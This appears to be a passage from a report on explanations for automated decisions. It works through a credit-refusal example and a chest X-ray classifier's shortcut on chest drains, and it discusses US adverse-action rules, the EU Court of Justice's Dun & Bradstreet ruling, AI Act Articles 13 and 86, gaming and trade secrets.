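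| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| Debt | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Open cards | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 52 | 63 | 72 |

The causal explanation depends on the comparison group. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on income (6 points), but compared with applicants in general, she falls furthest behind on debt (10 points). The lender could defend either one as the main reason. Either would help her appeal, because she could check whether the lender had recorded that figure correctly. She still wouldn't know whether correcting a mistake would change the decision. If her true income were $50,000, she would gain 3 points and the lender would still refuse her.

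She needs a counterfactual for recourse. An income of $60,000, a debt of $12,000 or three cards instead of five would each have brought her to exactly 60. Closing two cards is probably the easiest change, but cards come last in both comparisons, so a list of the main reasons can draw attention away from the easiest remedy.

The semifactual "even if you had earned $55,000, we would still have refused" would keep her from relying on a modest pay rise, but it wouldn't by itself point her to the cards.

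None of these explanations addresses whether the refusal was a mistake. If the lender knew that its classifier often wrongly refused self-employed people, a self-employed applicant could ask for a human review even though all her data were correct. But lenders can rarely measure these errors, because they don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. A lender would have to approve some of these people anyway or find out how they repaid loans from others.

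With a deep network, the lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution, for example with SHAP, so the stated reasons could be wrong. The lender would also have to keep the applicant's data as they were when it made the decision, and the version of the classifier that refused her, in case she appeals six months later. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that without the right data nobody can compute an explanation after the decision.

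### A missed collapsed lung

Suppose a hospital's classifier outputs "no collapsed lung" for a patient whose lung has collapsed. Like the classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues cite, it relies partly on chest drains, and this patient doesn't have one yet.

If the radiologist reads that the label was "no collapsed lung" because there was no drain, she can discount the label at once. But a text generator trained on doctors' reports would more likely write a justification such as "because the lung is fully expanded", which wouldn't reveal the classifier's reliance on drains.

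The counterfactual "had there been a drain, the label would have been 'collapsed lung'" offers no recourse, because nobody would insert a drain to change a label. It is much more useful to the developer, since it reveals that the model uses the drain as a shortcut. The semifactual "even if the image had been darker, the label would have been the same" might only make the radiologist more confident in an error.

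The failure-mode explanation, "often misses collapsed lungs when there is no drain", suits the radiologist best because she can see whether there is a drain. But she still can't learn from it how often a clear result is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients without drains have a collapsed lung, and that the classifier misses 20 of them (40%). If it correctly clears 931 of the other 950, then 951 patients get a clear result, and 20 of those results (2.1%) are wrong. The radiologist would have to recheck about 48 clear X-rays for each collapsed lung she found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a recheck takes and how dangerous a missed case is, and she can't learn either from an explanation of the classifier.

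How she gets the information matters too. One of Liao and colleagues' informants said that giving doctors more explanation meant less "seamless integration" with their work. Learning once that the classifier performs poorly on patients without drains would interrupt her less than reading a paragraph with every X-ray.

The developer needs the failure mode as well, followed by a test of the cause, such as editing drains out of X-rays.

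### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders who refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to explain how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The rule therefore requires what this report calls a faithful causal explanation.

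An adverse action notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't have to give a counterfactual, or even the direction in which a factor counted. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have wanted more specific reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives "their short residence in the area" as an example of a reason that would help consumers.

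The commentary also allows lenders to select reasons by comparing the applicant either with applicants who narrowly passed or with all applicants, as in the invented example. Neither comparison accounts for which change would have reversed the refusal. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the rule to AI. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms through a notice in the Federal Register. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

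The notice withdrew only guidance, and the regulation still requires lenders to give accurate reasons. However, the CFPB also announced that it was reducing enforcement. Changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 mainly concern other matters, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. An applicant who learns the true reason for a refusal may therefore have fewer grounds to challenge it.

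### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The main European ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, despite the refusal.

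On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that EU data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

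The Court also wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one, and leaves open whether one would be enough in other cases. Counterfactuals are also an imperfect basis for contesting a decision, because a true counterfactual can omit a factor that the applicant would want to challenge, as the law school example omitted race.

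Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and when other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may create risks. This comes closest to a duty to provide failure-mode explanations, but the instructions go to the organization using the system, such as a hospital or lender, rather than to the patient or applicant.

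The dates differ for the two examples:

| Provision | Credit scoring | Medical image reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates for Article 13. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, in which Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Systems that read medical images normally count as high-risk through EU medical device law instead.

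Article 86 may give a loan applicant little today. It applies to high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying credit scorers as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Systems already in use by then stay outside the Act's high-risk rules unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### A principle about knowledge limits

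The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. One of them, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should indicate that it can't find a bird.

This is a boundary condition in the reliability sense, and it suits oversight well. But it doesn't catch confident errors, and neither does rejecting uncertain inputs. The chest X-ray classifier might decline to label an X-ray of a knee but still output "no collapsed lung" with high confidence for the patient who has a collapsed lung and no drain.

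### Gaming and trade secrets

Mittelstadt lists gaming, the exposure of commercial secrets and deceptive explanations among the "alleged risks" of opening systems to scrutiny. The first two could happen with the invented lender. Suppose people with many cards default more often because they tend to be short of money. Closing two cards would get the applicant her loan without making her more likely to repay it. If enough applicants did the same, the number of cards would stop predicting default.

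The three counterfactuals also show that $16,000 of income, $8,000 of debt and two cards are each worth the same number of points. A competitor could work out much of the scoring formula from a few such letters.

The best reply to the worry that explanations help people game a model is that the problem lies in the factors the model uses. A lender that rewards people for paying off debt has little reason to hide this, because applicants who follow the advice should become safer borrowers. The lender can give less weight to factors that people can change without changing their risk. This reply is much less convincing for fraud detection, because the people most eager to learn how to pass may be the ones the system should stop.

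When a company claims that information is a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in advance for all such cases. The same arrangement might work for explanations that would help fraudsters, though honest applicants would have to rely on the authority or court to check the explanation for them.

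### Advice that does not help

A counterfactual can be true of the classifier and still be bad advice. The applicant might close two cards and then need one in an emergency. She might take a better-paid job and find that the lender penalises people who have just changed jobs. Or the lender might retrain its classifier before she reapplies, so that three cards are now too many.

Lenders could reduce this risk by suggesting only changes that are likely to improve an applicant's finances. They could also turn the counterfactual into a promise, such as approval if she returns within six months with a debt of $12,000 and nothing else has got worse. That would make the advice much more reliable, but the lender would bear the cost if its view of the credit risk changed. A lender that won't make such a promise should at least make clear that the counterfactual describes a past decision.

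### Factors left out of a causal sentence

A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of their income, even if their debt mattered almost as much. If it wants to avoid a dispute, it can choose the least controversial of several true reasons, and the applicant has no way to notice.

Some selection is unavoidable because people want one or two reasons, not a complete list. A sensible remedy is to restrict the lender's choice of reasons, as the US rule against omitting a principal reason does, and to let a regulator test whether other factors, such as profession or race, influence the classifier.

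### Why developers rarely advertise failures

Liao and colleagues' informants had to weigh explanations against legal and marketing concerns about exposing the algorithm. Explanations could also reveal odd cases that put users off, and one informant described a product as a "victim of trying to be too transparent". A company that reports that its classifier misses 40% of collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains may lose a sale to a competitor that hasn't measured its own miss rate.

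There are still commercial reasons to disclose failures. A hospital that knows about a model's weakness can arrange a second reading, which may prevent harm and a lawsuit. It is less clear whether disclosure reduces trust. The students in Linja's study lost trust in the self-driving car, but Cabrera and colleagues' warnings had no significant effect.

Article 13 will make some disclosure compulsory in the EU. The article covers foreseeable risks as well as known ones, but a developer that hasn't looked for an unusual failure can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for error rates on specific groups before they sign a contract and by running the classifier on their own labelled cases. Hospitals have good reason to run their own tests even when the supplier is honest, because their patients and X-ray machines may differ from those in the developer's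 tests.
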